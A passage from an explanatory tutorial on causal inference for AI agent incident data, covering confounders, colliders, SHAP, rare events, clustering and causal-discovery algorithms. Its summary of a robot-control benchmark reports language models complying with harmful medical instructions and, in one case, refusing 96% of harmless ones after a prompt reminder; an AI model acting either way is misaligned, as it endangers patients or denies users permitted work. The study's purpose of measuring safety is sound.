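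Weighting also gives the same answer. Each session is weighted by the inverse of the probability of its approval status, given its stakes. One in ten low-stakes sessions had approval, so each approved low-stakes session counts ten times, while each approved high-stakes session counts 1.25 times. The 162 incidents with approval become 220 in 20,000 weighted sessions, and the 116 without it become 440. The weights also show a weakness in the estimate, since each of the two incidents in approved low-stakes sessions now counts as ten.

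### When a coefficient is an effect

The software's output doesn't show whether 0.49 is an effect or just an association. The epidemiology textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives three conditions under which an analyst can treat observational data like an experiment that assigned the feature at random within each group, but it calls these conditions "often heroic".

Consistency requires that the feature correspond to a well-defined intervention. "Human approval" may cover both an engineer who reads every command and a user who clicks "accept" forty times an hour. If the logs mix the two, the coefficient measures the effect of that mixture, and a company that introduces only the second kind of approval should not expect its risk to halve.

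Exchangeability requires that, among sessions with the same recorded covariates, the sessions with approval would have been as risky without it as the sessions that had no approval. This fails if staff send the most dangerous of the high-stakes sessions to approval, and approval then prevents more harm than the estimate implies. It also fails if careful teams both ask for approval and write better instructions, and approval then prevents less harm than the estimate implies. An analyst can't tell which of these is happening by collecting more sessions of the same kind, but can calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn the result.

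Positivity requires that every kind of session have some chance of occurring both with and without the feature. A regression can hide a failure of this condition. If every high-stakes session had gone through approval, the software would still report a coefficient for approval, based entirely on the low-stakes sessions. It would also predict an incident rate for unapproved high-stakes sessions, even though the data contained no such sessions.

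Regression adds an assumption about the shape of the relationship. The model above assumes that approval has the same odds ratio at both levels of stakes. The two odds ratios are nearly equal here (0.50 and 0.49), but in real logs approvers may catch dramatic mistakes and miss dull ones. An analyst can relax the assumption by adding a term that multiplies approval by stakes, but this makes the estimate for each level less certain.

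### Which covariates to include

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) explains, for each of 17 small causal graphs, whether adding a variable to the regression brings the estimate closer to the causal effect. The table applies the most useful of these cases to human approval.

| Variable | Place in the causal graph | Include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes of the session | Affects approval and incidents | Yes |
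| The company's rule for requiring approval | Carries the influence of stakes to approval | Yes, especially if nobody recorded the stakes |
| Destructive commands executed | Approval affects it, and it affects harm | No, if the total effect is wanted |
| Customer complaint afterwards | The incident causes it | No |
| Model version, if unrelated to approval | Affects incidents only | Optional; it can make the estimate more precise |
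| Whether an approver happened to be on duty | Affects approval only | No; it makes the estimate less precise |

As the second row shows, if staff decide on approval purely by following a written rule, the analyst needs to control only for the inputs to that rule, not for everything that makes a session dangerous.

The last row goes against the common instinct to adjust for everything that predicts the feature. If some confounding remains, adjusting for such a variable can also amplify it. The adjustment removes variation in approval that is unrelated to the confounders, so confounded variation makes up a larger share of what is left. An approver's presence may be more useful as a natural experiment, which a later section covers.

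Controlling for a mediator can hide a feature's effect, though mediators are tempting controls because they predict incidents well. For example, if approvers prevent harm by rejecting destructive commands, a regression that holds the number of executed commands fixed may show no benefit from approval.

Colliders can distort the estimate more, especially when they determine which sessions stay in the logs. Suppose the company keeps every session that had an approval, because approvals leave an audit record, and every session with an incident, but only a tenth of the rest. Among high-stakes sessions without approval, the archive holds 80 incidents and 192 uneventful sessions, an apparent incident rate of 29%. With approval the rate is still 2%. Approval therefore seems to prevent more than 90% of incidents instead of half, and adjusting for stakes does not remove this bias. To correct the estimate,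 the analyst has to know the retention rule and count each sampled uneventful session ten times.

Adjusting for a variable can also bias the estimate even if the variable was recorded before the feature was set. For example, the score on an onboarding questionnaire might depend on how cautious a customer is and how complicated its systems are. If caution leads to approval, complexity leads to incidents, and caution and complexity are otherwise unrelated, the score is a collider. Adjusting for it creates a correlation between caution and complexity, which biases an estimate that would otherwise have been unbiased. Statisticians disagree about how often this pattern, known as M-bias, matters in practice, but it shows why analysts need to draw the causal graph before running the regression.

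### Why one regression cannot rank the causes

A typical incident analysis ends with a table of coefficients for variables such as approval, stakes and user experience. Readers mistake this table for a list of causes in order of importance. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named this error after the place where medical papers usually print such a table.

In the company's logistic model, high stakes multiply the odds of an incident by about 10. But the incident rate is 2.4% in high-stakes sessions and 0.38% in low-stakes ones, a ratio of only about 6. Both figures are correct. High stakes lead to more approval, which prevents some of the harm, and the coefficient leaves out this indirect protection because the model holds approval fixed. The coefficient for stakes therefore estimates only a direct effect, while the coefficient for approval in the same table estimates a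 total effect.

Some coefficients can also be more confounded than others. Suppose some customers run fragile systems, which lead staff to class their sessions as high-stakes and also make incidents more likely. Approval depends on fragility only through the stakes, so holding the stakes fixed isolates the effect of approval, but the coefficient for stakes absorbs part of the effect of fragility. If the model also includes the user's seniority, and senior users take on more high-stakes work, the coefficient for seniority is biased too, because stakes is a collider between seniority and fragility, which both cause high stakes.

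Westreich and Greenland advise reporting only the estimate for the feature of interest and listing the adjustment variables in a footnote, or fitting a separate model for each feature. *Reflection on modern methods* likewise states that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. The company would therefore estimate the effect of approval with a model that includes both approval and stakes, and the total effect of stakes with a model that omits approval. Direct effects can also be worth reporting if the analyst labels them as direct. Few published rankings of incident "drivers" could meet this standard, because a single model rarely contains the right adjustment set for more than one or two of its variables.

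### What SHAP values explain

The same problem arises with machine-learning models, where it is easier to overlook. Analysts often train a flexible model to predict incidents and then compute SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the input features. A bar chart of average SHAP values is easily mistaken for a ranking of causes.

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues tested a causal reading of a predictive model on simulated data with known effects. They generated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained a model to predict who would renew. The three most important features were discounts, advertising and the number of bugs a customer reported. According to the SHAP values, reporting more bugs went with a higher chance of renewal, although reporting had no effect and encountering bugs slightly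 reduced renewals. The association arose because keen customers used the product more, and so found and reported more bugs. Discounts increased renewals but appeared to reduce them, because sales staff gave the largest discounts to the least interested customers.

The SHAP values correctly described the model, which used bug reports to predict renewals. Similarly, an incident model trained without data on stakes would use approval to predict higher risk, and its SHAP values would show this.

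Advertising had no effect on renewals either, but the model attributed one to it because advertising summarised two features that did affect renewals. Dillon and colleagues corrected this estimate with double machine learning, which uses one model to predict the feature from the confounders and another to predict the outcome from them. The analyst then tests whether what the first model leaves unexplained is related to what the second leaves unexplained. The method correctly found no evidence that advertising mattered (p = 0.85), but it still estimated a large negative effect for discounts because the data did not include how much each customer needed the product.

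When the causal graph is uncertain, Dillon and colleagues consider it generally safer to control for a variable than to leave it out, because wrongly including a variable tends to hide a real effect, while wrongly omitting one tends to produce a spurious one. That seems reasonable when the variable is either a confounder or a mediator, but it is poor advice for colliders, as the archive of approved sessions shows.

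### Rare incidents and features that move together

When incidents are rare, their number limits what a regression can estimate, almost regardless of the number of sessions. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001), which studies wars between pairs of countries, shows that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events. In a simple case from the paper, the estimated log odds are too low by roughly one half divided by the number of events. With five incidents, that makes the estimated risk about 10% too low, whether they occurred in 5,000 sessions or 5 million.

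They also show how to run the regression on a case-control sample. The coefficients of the features need no correction, but the intercept does, because incidents are far more common in the sample than in reality. The analyst subtracts this quantity from it:

log[ ((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ)) ]

Here τ is the share of all sessions that had an incident and ȳ is the share in the sample. For the earlier sample of 1,000 incidents and 4,000 controls from 10 million sessions, the correction is 7.82. Applying it recovers the rate of 0.57 incidents per 10,000 sessions with narrow permissions. King and Zeng see little reason to collect more than about two to five controls per case.

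A regression may have no finite best estimate of a feature's effect when some combination of features has no incidents. For example, if the two incidents in approved low-stakes sessions had not happened, a model with a separate approval effect for each level of stakes would have no finite best estimate for the low-stakes group, and the software would print whatever large number it had reached when it stopped. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* (Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues, 2023) warns that sparse data can produce impossibly large odds ratios even when a finite estimate exists.

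A popular remedy is Firth's method, which in simple tables is equivalent to adding half an event and half a non-event to each group. It keeps the coefficients finite but pulls predicted risks towards 50%, which can raise them considerably when the outcome is rare. In *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026) applied it to infections among 2,717 surgical patients. The standardised risk for smokers rose from 1.71% to 2.16%, and the ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' rose from 3.6 to 4.2. Two proposed corrections gave ratios of 4.2 and 3.0. The four methods disagree because there were only 15 infections. One infected smoker, among only six smokers in the more severely ill group, accounts for about 40% of the smokers' standardised risk in the uncorrected estimate. With so few events, reporting the counts is more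 honest than arguing about the method.

The data also contain little information about the separate effects of features that customers usually turn on together. Suppose customers who turn on approval nearly always turn on a sandbox too, a sealed environment that limits what the agent can reach. Only the few customers who use one without the other help distinguish the two effects. In a linear regression, a correlation of 0.95 between two features makes the standard error of each coefficient about three times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Dropping the sandbox from the model would shrink the standard error for approval, but approval's coefficient would then include the sandbox's effect. The company could instead estimate the effect of adopting both together, which may be the decision it faces anyway, or turn them on separately for some customers.

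### Repeated records from one customer or model family

The interval from 0.37 to 0.64 treats the 20,000 sessions as independent. Suppose they came from 40 customers with 500 sessions each, and that each customer used approval either always or never. Sessions from one customer share its systems, staff and habits, so the five-hundredth adds much less information than the first. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per customer and ρ is the correlation between two sessions from the same customer. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the factor is about 6 and the interval widens to between 0.25 and 0.94, which barely excludes 1, the value that would mean approval has no effect.

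The same problem arises when researchers compare language models, because models from one developer share data, tools and training methods. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical ability across languages, includes a term for each model family so that versions of the same model are not treated as independent observations. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), another multilingual test, also lets the benefit of model size differ between families. Without these terms, the confidence intervals in *INCLUDE-2.0* would be too narrow.

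Mixed-effects models give each family or customer its own baseline and assume that the baselines follow a bell curve. Analysts can instead keep the ordinary regression and correct its standard errors for clustering. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects the two approaches and recommends comparing them, since a simple mixed model assumes that records are equally correlated within every cluster. A third option, generalised estimating equations, estimates the average effect across the whole population. *Not What, But How* (2026) uses this method to compare three language models' answers to the same posts, treating the three answers to each post as a cluster.

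A mixed model corrects the uncertainty, but it does not fully remove confounding between clusters. It assumes that customers' baselines are unrelated to the features, which is false if cautious customers both choose approval and have fewer incidents for other reasons. An analyst can avoid that assumption by giving each customer a separate fixed baseline, so that sessions are compared only within the same customer. But customers who always or never use approval then contribute nothing to the estimate of approval's effect, and that includes all 40 customers in the example.

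### Seventy-two models and a hospital robot

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, applied several of these methods to a safety outcome. They tested 72 language models as the controller of a simulated robot in a patient's room. Each model received a description of the room, a list of 11 skills and one of 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medication. The model could refuse or reply with a plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then judged whether the response broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate, the share of responses that broke these principles, ranged from 6.3% to 98.1% across models and averaged 54.4%.

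Unlike in incident logs, differences in use cannot confound this comparison, because every model received the same instructions in the same room. However, the effects of the various things that went into building the models still cannot be separated from one another.

Newer models tended to violate the principles less. The rank correlation between violation rate and release date was −0.61, where −1 would mean that each newer model had a lower violation rate than every older one. The correlation was weaker within each type of model, at −0.40 among the 26 proprietary models and −0.46 among the 46 open-weight models. The proprietary models had a much lower median violation rate (23.7% against 72.8%), so part of the overall correlation probably arises because they tended to be newer.

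Nakao and Takemoto fitted a mixed-effects regression to 45 open-weight models from four families to separate release date from model size. A release date one standard deviation later was associated with a violation rate 13 percentage points lower (95% interval 8.5 to 17.6), and an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of size with a rate 10.5 points lower (5.5 to 15.4). A logistic version using all 12,150 individual responses gave consistent results, with odds ratios of about 0.50 for date and 0.54 for size.

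The estimated variance between families was zero. Nakao and Takemoto infer from this that size and recency largely explain the differences between families, but they call the result suggestive because there were only four families.

There are further reasons for doubt. With a family variance of zero, the mixed model reduces to an ordinary regression that treats all 45 models as independent, yet 14 of the 46 open-weight models were medical fine-tunes, each paired with a general-purpose counterpart. Family and release date also overlap. All the Llama models belonged to or derived from the Llama 3 generation, which Meta began releasing in 2024, and all had violation rates above 60%. The Qwen and Gemma models included later generations. The regression therefore has little information to separate the effect of a later release from the effect of not being a Llama model.

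Postponing the launch of a finished model would not make it refuse more instructions, so release date must stand for other things that changed over the period. Nakao and Takemoto favour better alignment methods as the explanation, which is plausible. Newer models of a given size are also more capable in general, and a more capable model may be better at recognising that a change to a life-support machine is dangerous. Developers of later models may also have trained on more examples resembling the test's scenarios, which the researchers adapted from an earlier list of prohibited uses. The regression includes no measure of any of these factors.

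Greater overall caution is another possible explanation. The researchers rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one and counted refusals. Across all 72 models, violation rates were almost unrelated to these needless refusals (a correlation of −0.10), so indiscriminate refusal does not explain the general pattern. But the correlation was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models, so caution may explain some of the differences within those families.

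The evidence supports calling size and release date predictors of safety performance among open-weight models, though the study's abstract calls them "the primary determinants of safety performance." Their coefficients also raise the Table 2 problem. If developers changed the sizes of their models over time, the coefficient for date omits any part of the trend that those changes caused. Separating the possible causes requires data on how developers trained each model, which a later section discusses.

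Two other comparisons in the study come closer to isolating a cause. One matches each medical fine-tune with its general-purpose counterpart, which holds much of the training history fixed. Seven of the 14 medical models had lower violation rates than their counterparts, and the average difference of 3.4 points was well within what chance could produce. The direction of the difference varied by developer, so the average may hide real effects of particular training recipes.

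The researchers also changed a deployment feature directly, by adding reminders to behave responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with violation rates above 80%. The average rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. Since they ran the same models on the same instructions, the reminder is a far more credible cause of that drop than release date is of the trend. The reminder also made one small medical model, MedGemma 4B, refuse 96% of harmless instructions, up from 7%.

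## How causal discovery works and what it leaves undecided

An analyst needs a causal graph to choose an adjustment set. In the examples so far, the graph came from knowledge of how the company works. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from the data by searching for graphs that would produce the observed pattern of correlations. *Comparing Causal Bayesian Networks Estimated from Data* names PC, FCI and greedy equivalence search (GES) as arguably the three most studied and applied of these algorithms.

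Suppose a company has records of 400 agent sessions. For each session, A is the autonomy granted, measured as the share of the agent's actions that needed no approval, L is the session's length, and Y is the harm score reviewers gave it afterwards. After the analyst standardises each variable to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlations are 0.5 between A and L, 0.4 between A and Y, and 0.5 between L and Y.

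The company could restrict autonomy or cap session length, and wants to know how each would affect harm. Autonomy might lengthen sessions, because an agent that never waits for approval keeps going. Long sessions might also raise autonomy, because users get tired of approving actions and turn off the approval prompts. The right regression depends on which of these is true.

### What correlations reveal about arrows

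Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, among cases with the same value of the third, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Suppose autonomy (A) affects harm (Y) only by increasing session length (L), so the graph is A → L → Y. Then A and Y are correlated, but the correlation disappears among sessions of equal length. The same happens if length affects both autonomy and harm (A ← L → Y), or if harm affects length and length affects autonomy (A ← L ← Y). Because all three graphs imply the same independences, testing for independence can't distinguish them, however much data we have on these three variables.

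In a collider (A → L ← Y), A and Y are independent but become dependent when the analyst holds L fixed. None of the other three graphs can produce this pattern, so in this case the data determine the directions of the arrows.

In general, two graphs belong to the same equivalence class exactly when they join the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. A v-structure is a collider whose two causes are not joined. *Reversible MCMC on Markov Equivalence Classes of Sparse Directed Acyclic Graphs* (He, Jia and Yu, 2013) cites this rule as a result by Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl.

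In the company's data, every pair of variables is correlated and stays correlated when the third is held fixed, so every pair must be joined by an edge. A v-structure requires two variables with no edge between them, so there can be none here, and all six ways of ordering the three variables give equivalent graphs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that an analyst who only wants to describe the data can pick any graph in this class, but the choice matters once someone uses it to predict the effect of an intervention.

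The triangle is a bad case because information about direction comes from missing edges, and a triangle has none. When He and colleagues sampled equivalence classes of sparse graphs, which have few edges for their number of variables, they found that most edges in most classes had a fixed direction.

### What the algorithms assume

Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, list four assumptions behind the PC algorithm.

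Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, once its direct causes are held fixed. An analyst can therefore use a causal graph to derive the independences that the data should show.

Faithfulness is the converse assumption, that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. It fails when effects cancel. Suppose autonomy (A) lengthens sessions (L) by 0.5, session length raises harm (Y) by 0.4, and autonomy also lowers harm directly by 0.2, perhaps because users who approve every step introduce mistakes. The indirect effect, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, cancels the direct one, so A and Y are uncorrelated. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness will remove the edge between them and then draw A → L ← Y, in which harm causes long sessions.

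Exact cancellation would be unlikely in most natural systems, but it is more likely in a company that adjusts its controls until incident rates look acceptable. If managers tighten approval rules for each type of task until all types have the same incident rate, task type will be statistically independent of incidents even though it strongly affects them.

Causal sufficiency means that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. Few incident logs come close to meeting this condition. In the example, a single hidden variable can account for all three correlations. If task difficulty correlates 0.63 with autonomy, 0.79 with length and 0.63 with harm, then multiplying these figures in pairs gives correlations of about 0.5 between autonomy and length, 0.4 between autonomy and harm, and 0.5 between length and harm, even if neither autonomy nor length affects harm.

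The fourth assumption is that the statistical tests give the right answers. Averin and colleagues consider it the most fragile assumption in practice, but also the one analysts can control most, through their choice of test, significance level and sample size. Analysts of incident data have less control over sample size, because no responsible company would cause more incidents to collect data. Averin and colleagues also cite a proof by Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters that a test of conditional independence which controls false alarms for every continuous distribution has no power to detect any dependence. Every usable test therefore assumes something about the shape of the relationships.

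PC and GES also assume that the graph has no loops, and the standard tests assume that the records are independent. Sessions from the same customer violate the independence assumption, as they do in regression.

### The PC algorithm

PC, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by joining every pair of variables and then removes edges. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, set out the steps:

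1. Test each pair for correlation, and remove the edge between any pair that appears independent.
2. Test each pair that is still joined while holding fixed one neighbour of either variable, then two neighbours, and so on. If some set of neighbours makes the pair independent, remove the edge and record that separating set.
3. Look for triples X – Z – Y in which X and Y are not joined. If Z is not in the separating set for X and Y, draw X → Z ← Y.
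4. Orient further edges where one direction would create a new v-structure or a loop. For example, if X → Z and Z – Y, and X and Y are not joined, then Z → Y. If X → Z → Y and X – Y, then X → Y.

For variables with a joint normal distribution, the usual test uses the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing what a third variable predicts linearly. For A and Y given L it is

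(0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.5²)) = 0.2

The test converts a partial correlation r into a statistic that behaves like a standard normal variable if the true value is zero:

z = √(n − k − 3) × ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Here n is the number of sessions and k is the number of variables held fixed. With 400 sessions, r = 0.2 gives z = 4.03, above the threshold of 1.96 for a 5% significance level. The other five tests give larger values. PC therefore removes no edges, finds no triple to orient, and returns a triangle with no arrowheads.

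In PC's output, an arrow X → Y means that every graph in the equivalence class has that arrow. A plain line means that the arrow points one way in some graphs in the class and the other way in others. No line or arrow between two variables means that neither directly affects the other. All three readings depend on the assumptions above.

PC runs many tests, and each result determines which tests come next, so the significance level is not the probability that the graph is wrong. Colombo and Maathuis treat it as a tuning parameter, with smaller values tending to give fewer edges. They also found that the original algorithm's output can depend on the order of the columns in the data file. They ran it on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast samples, shuffling the columns each time. Every run returned roughly 5,000 edges, but about 2,000 of the edges found across the runs appeared in no more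 than half of them. Their modified version, PC-stable, updates the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round of tests, so the column order no longer affects which edges it finds. The problem is usually minor with a dozen deployment features, but there is no reason not to use PC-stable.

### Greedy equivalence search

GES replaces separate tests with one score for the whole graph. The usual choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which an analyst can write as

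score = log-likelihood − ½ ln(n) × number of parameters

The log-likelihood measures how probable the data are under the graph's best-fitting model. The second term penalises complexity, and with 400 sessions it subtracts 3.0 points per edge. Software often reports BIC multiplied by −2, in which case lower is better.

GES starts with no edges. In its insertion phase, it repeatedly makes the single addition that raises the score most, until no addition helps. In its deletion phase, it removes edges in the same way. It moves between equivalence classes rather than individual graphs, so it doesn't compare graphs that must have the same score. Searching every graph is infeasible. *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* (2012) reports that there are 2.3 × 10⁷² possible graphs on 20 variables.

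In a linear model with normal noise, adding an edge raises the log-likelihood by −(n/2) ln(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two variables given the existing causes of the one that receives the arrow. In the company's data, the edge between A and L adds 57.5 points, as does the edge between L and Y. The last edge, between A and Y, adds only 8.2 because L already accounts for most of the correlation between them. All three gains exceed the penalty, so GES finds the same triangle as PC.

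The total gain is 123.2 points. Starting instead with an arrow from A to Y gains 34.9, and making both A and Y causes of L adds 88.4, for a total of 123.2 again. The other orderings give the same total, so BIC, like independence tests, cannot distinguish among the six graphs.

Chickering (2002), in *Optimal Structure Identification With Greedy Search*, proved a conjecture which implies that this kind of two-phase search will find the right equivalence class, given enough data and a faithful distribution. With limited data, the search can add a wrong edge early. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2025), in *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*, simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 records from a known graph with four variables and compared the candidate edges at the second step. In 31 of them, the highest-scoring candidate joined two variables that the true graph does not join. The later deletion phase may fail to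 remove such an edge.

Their algorithm, LGES, makes the insertion phase more cautious. There are often several ways to insert an edge between the same two variables, depending on how the surrounding edges point. If one of these ways lowers the score, the two variables are probably independent given some set of other variables, so LGES skips the pair for now. In simulations, this made the search up to ten times faster and cut structural errors by up to half. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that one version of the rule still finds the right class with unlimited data, but they have only partial guarantees for the stricter version. LGES can't resolve the triangle, because the ambiguity there comes from the data rather than the search.

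### From a set of graphs to a range of effects

If the harm in a session cannot affect that session's autonomy or length, Y comes last, and the company can use this fact, which the algorithms do not have, to rule out four of the six orderings. In both remaining graphs autonomy and length affect harm, and the graphs differ only in the direction of the arrow between A and L.

| | Total effect of autonomy on harm | Total effect of length on harm |
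|---|---|---|
| Autonomy drives length (A → L) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Length drives autonomy (L → A) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Each figure is an ordinary regression coefficient. Regressing Y on A alone gives 0.4, and regressing it on L alone gives 0.5. Regressing Y on both gives (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.2 for A and (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.4 for L. The regression without length gives autonomy's effect if length is a mediator (A → L), and the regression with length gives it if length is a confounder (L → A).

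Autonomy's total effect is the sum of its direct and indirect effects. If A → L, autonomy has a direct effect of 0.2 and an indirect effect through L of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, for a total of 0.4. If L → A, only the direct effect of 0.2 remains. Restricting autonomy would therefore reduce incidents twice as much if A → L as it would if L → A.

Maathuis, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2009), in *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data*, turned this reasoning into a method called IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent"). An analyst first estimates the equivalence class, for example with PC. For each feature, IDA then finds every set of direct causes that the class allows, and regresses the outcome on the feature and each set. If a set includes the outcome, IDA records an effect of zero. The result is a list of possible effects. For autonomy, the list contains 0.4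 and 0.2 if harm is assumed to come last. Without that assumption it also contains 0, because harm comes before autonomy in three of the six orderings.

Maathuis and colleagues rank variables by the smallest absolute value in each variable's list, which they use as a lower bound on the size of its effect. With harm last, the bound is 0.2 for autonomy and 0.4 for session length, so length ranks higher, although the two effects are equal if A → L. The ranking is a sensible way to choose which experiment to run first, but not to decide which feature is to blame.

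IDA can also record how many graphs give each value of the effect. Maathuis and Nandy (2015), in *A review of some recent advances in causal inference*, suggest that if most graphs in a class imply a positive effect, an analyst might guess that the effect is positive. This guess treats the graphs as equally probable, which they rarely are. Half of the six orderings imply that autonomy has no effect on harm, but only because they place harm before autonomy.

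A company that plans to change both autonomy and session length could forecast the effect on harm without learning which feature affects the other, provided there are no hidden common causes. If it lowers both by one standard deviation, harm falls by 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 in either graph, because setting both variables overrides the arrow between them. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (Nandy, Maathuis and Richardson, 2014) extends IDA to such combined changes.

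That condition applies to every figure in the table. If task difficulty produces all the correlations, the true effect of autonomy is zero, which lies outside IDA's range of 0.2 to 0.4. The list covers only uncertainty about the direction of arrows. Maathuis and Nandy add that the regressions' standard errors also understate the uncertainty, because they assume the estimated graph is correct. One partial remedy is to rerun the whole procedure on random subsets of the data and see which edges keep appearing.

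### How a small sample changes the graph

Suppose the company had 50 sessions instead of 400, with the same correlations. Adding the edge between A and Y would raise the log-likelihood by only 1.0, less than the penalty of 2.0, so GES would leave it out. PC would also remove it, because z would fall to 1.37. The other two edges are strong enough that both algorithms would keep them.

The output is then A – L – Y. If harm must come last, this output allows A → L → Y or A ← L → Y, and in the second graph autonomy has no effect on harm. A reader who took the missing edge between A and Y literally could conclude that approval rules might be useless, even though only the number of sessions had changed. Using IDA is less prone to this error than reading the graph directly, because for A ← L → Y it still regresses Y on A and L and returns 0.2 rather than zero.

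Between these sample sizes, the answer depends on the method. At 100 sessions, PC keeps the edge at a 5% significance level but removes it at 1%. GES leaves it out and would need about 117 sessions to include it.

Sampling noise can also make PC miss a real edge. If the true partial correlation is 0.2, PC at the 5% level will miss the edge in about 72% of samples of 50 sessions, compared with about 2% of samples of 400. A regression on the smaller sample would show this uncertainty as a wide confidence interval around 0.2, but a causal graph would just omit the edge, which looks the same as good evidence of no effect.

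### FCI and hidden common causes

FCI ("fast causal inference") drops the assumption that the data include all common causes. It begins like PC, by removing edges. It then runs further tests, because two variables with no direct link may become independent only when the analyst controls for variables that are not neighbours of either. Finally, it marks both ends of every remaining edge with a circle, meaning "unknown", then replaces circles with arrowheads or tails where v-structures and an extended set of rules allow.

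An arrowhead at a variable means that it does not cause the variable at the other end. A tail means that it does.

| FCI output | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y, directly or through other variables; some hidden common cause may also link them |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other; a hidden common cause links them |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X; X may cause Y, a hidden common cause may link them, or both |
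| X o–o Y | The data leave the relationship open |

An arrow in FCI's output therefore means something different from an arrow in PC's. PC's arrow represents a direct effect relative to the recorded variables, assuming there are no hidden common causes.

For the company's triangle, FCI returns a circle at both ends of every edge. Adding the knowledge that harm comes last puts arrowheads at Y, giving A o→ Y and L o→ Y. These arrowheads mean only that harm does not cause autonomy or length, which the analyst had already assumed. The output is correct and nearly useless, but it summarizes the evidence more fairly than IDA's range does if someone suspects that task difficulty matters.

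Desjardins (2013), in *On the Semi-Markov Equivalence of Causal Models*, explains why the ambiguity is so much larger when hidden variables are allowed. An equivalence class then contains infinitely many graphs rather than a finite number, because one can always add another hidden cause without changing the pattern of dependence among the measured variables.

### Adding a randomised cohort

More sessions of the same kind would produce the same triangle. A new variable can distinguish between graphs that fit the data equally well, if the company knows where that variable belongs in the graph. Suppose the company had randomly assigned each session a default level of permissions, R. Users can override the default, so its correlation with the autonomy actually granted is 0.6 rather than 1. Suppose also that R affects length and harm only through autonomy.

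| | Correlation of R with length | Correlation of R with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy drives length | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Length drives autonomy | 0 | 0.12 |
| Task difficulty drives all three | 0 | 0 |

If autonomy affects length, the cohort affects length through autonomy, and the correlation between cohort and length is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If length affects autonomy instead, the cohort has no effect on length, and the correlation is zero. In a sample of 400 sessions, a correlation of 0.30 is about six standard errors from zero, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

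PC uses the same information, but how many arrows it can orient alone depends on whether length drives autonomy. If it does, PC removes the edge between R and L without holding anything fixed, so A is not in their separating set, and step 3 gives R → A ← L. PC removes the edge between R and Y after holding both A and L fixed. Since R → A, and R is not joined to Y, step 4 gives A → Y. Then L → Y must hold, because the opposite arrow would create a loop with L → A → Y. PC therefore orients every arrow from the data, without assuming that harm comes last.

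Now suppose autonomy affects session length. R is then independent of L and of Y once A is held fixed, so there is no v-structure and PC returns only lines without arrowheads. The analyst has to add the assumption that nothing in the session can cause the random assignment, which gives the first arrow, R → A. Step 4 then gives A → L and A → Y, and the assumption that harm comes last gives L → Y.

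GES gets the same results by scoring graphs. Once R and A are joined, it can add L either as a second cause of A or as an effect of A. If length drives autonomy, the first option raises the score by 99 points and the second by 57.5. If autonomy drives length, the gains are 39 and 57.5 points, respectively.

When R and L are uncorrelated, session length may drive autonomy, or a hidden cause, such as the size of the task, may drive both. FCI marks this uncertainty as L o→ A. If task size affects harm only through autonomy and length, autonomy's effect on harm is 0.2 in both cases. The effect of capping session length is 0.5 if length drives autonomy, but 0.4 if it does not, because a cap would then leave autonomy unchanged.

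The weaker correlations in the table are also easy to miss. If length drives autonomy, R and Y have a correlation of 0.12, and with 400 sessions PC will fail to detect it about a third of the time. It then removes the edge between R and Y too early, with an empty separating set, and step 3 produces R → A ← Y, which wrongly implies that harm causes autonomy. Averin and colleagues warn more generally that a missed dependence removes an edge and can misdirect others, while a false alarm adds an edge.

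Other algorithms use interventions in the search itself. *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* (2011) extends GES to datasets in which researchers set some of the variables. These interventions make the equivalence classes smaller. Ejaz and Bareinboim propose a simpler final step. To orient a plain line between X and Y, their procedure checks whether X still helps to predict Y in the data where someone set X but not Y. If it does, the arrow runs from X to Y. Otherwise, it runs from Y to X.

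A company with a randomised cohort may not need these algorithms, because it can estimate autonomy's effect on harm directly from R, as a later section explains.

### Assuming a shape for the noise

Some methods assume more about how each variable arises, which lets them orient arrows without an intervention. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) treats them as a separate family from methods like PC and GES. The best known, LiNGAM, assumes linear effects and noise that is not normally distributed.

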